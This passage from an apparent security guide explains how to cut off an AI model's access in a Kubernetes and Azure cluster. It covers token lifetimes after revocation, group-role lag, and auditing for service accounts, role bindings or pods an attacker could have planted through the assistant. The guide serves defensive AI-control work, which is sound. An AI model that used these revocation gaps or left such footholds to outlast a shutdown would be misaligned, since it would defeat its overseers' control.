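Kubernetes is stricter with its own service accounts. When the API server receives a service account token, it also checks that the account exists, so the tokens soon stop working after the account is deleted. Creating a new account with the same name doesn't make them valid again, because the new account has a different internal identifier.

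Azure does not check every token this way. Role assignments can also remain after someone deletes the identity they belong to, so a token issued earlier may still work. The script therefore removes the role itself, which usually takes effect within minutes.

| Credential | How long a copy may keep working | What stops it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's service account token | Up to eight hours, as Dana issued it | Deleting the service account |
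| Dana's Azure access token | Up to 90 minutes after someone blocks her account | Removing her roles in Azure and the cluster |
| A managed identity's access token | About 24 hours | Removing the identity's roles |
| A local admin certificate | Up to two years | Replacing the cluster's certificates |

Rights that come from a group can remain after a user is removed from it, because a token issued before the change may still list the group until the token expires. Microsoft states that the cluster automatically reflects any change in a user's or group's status, which is right for new logins. Lampwick can avoid the delay by giving roles directly to the assistant's identity instead of to a group.

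The script depends on the assistant having its own identity. Under the original setup, Dana would have to block her own login.

She also has to look for anything the assistant left behind. Before the shut-off, an attacker could have used the assistant to create another service account, a role binding or a pod, all of which would remain after the script ran. The smaller audit log is enough for this search because it includes every `create` request. The role Dana wrote would have prevented the assistant from creating any of these, but with cluster-admin rights it could have created dozens.

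Dana can rehearse the shut-off at a quiet time. She would copy the assistant's token to another machine, run the script, and keep sending a harmless request with the copy until the API server refuses it. She can do the same with an Azure token. The time each token keeps working after she runs the script is how long a thief could still use it.
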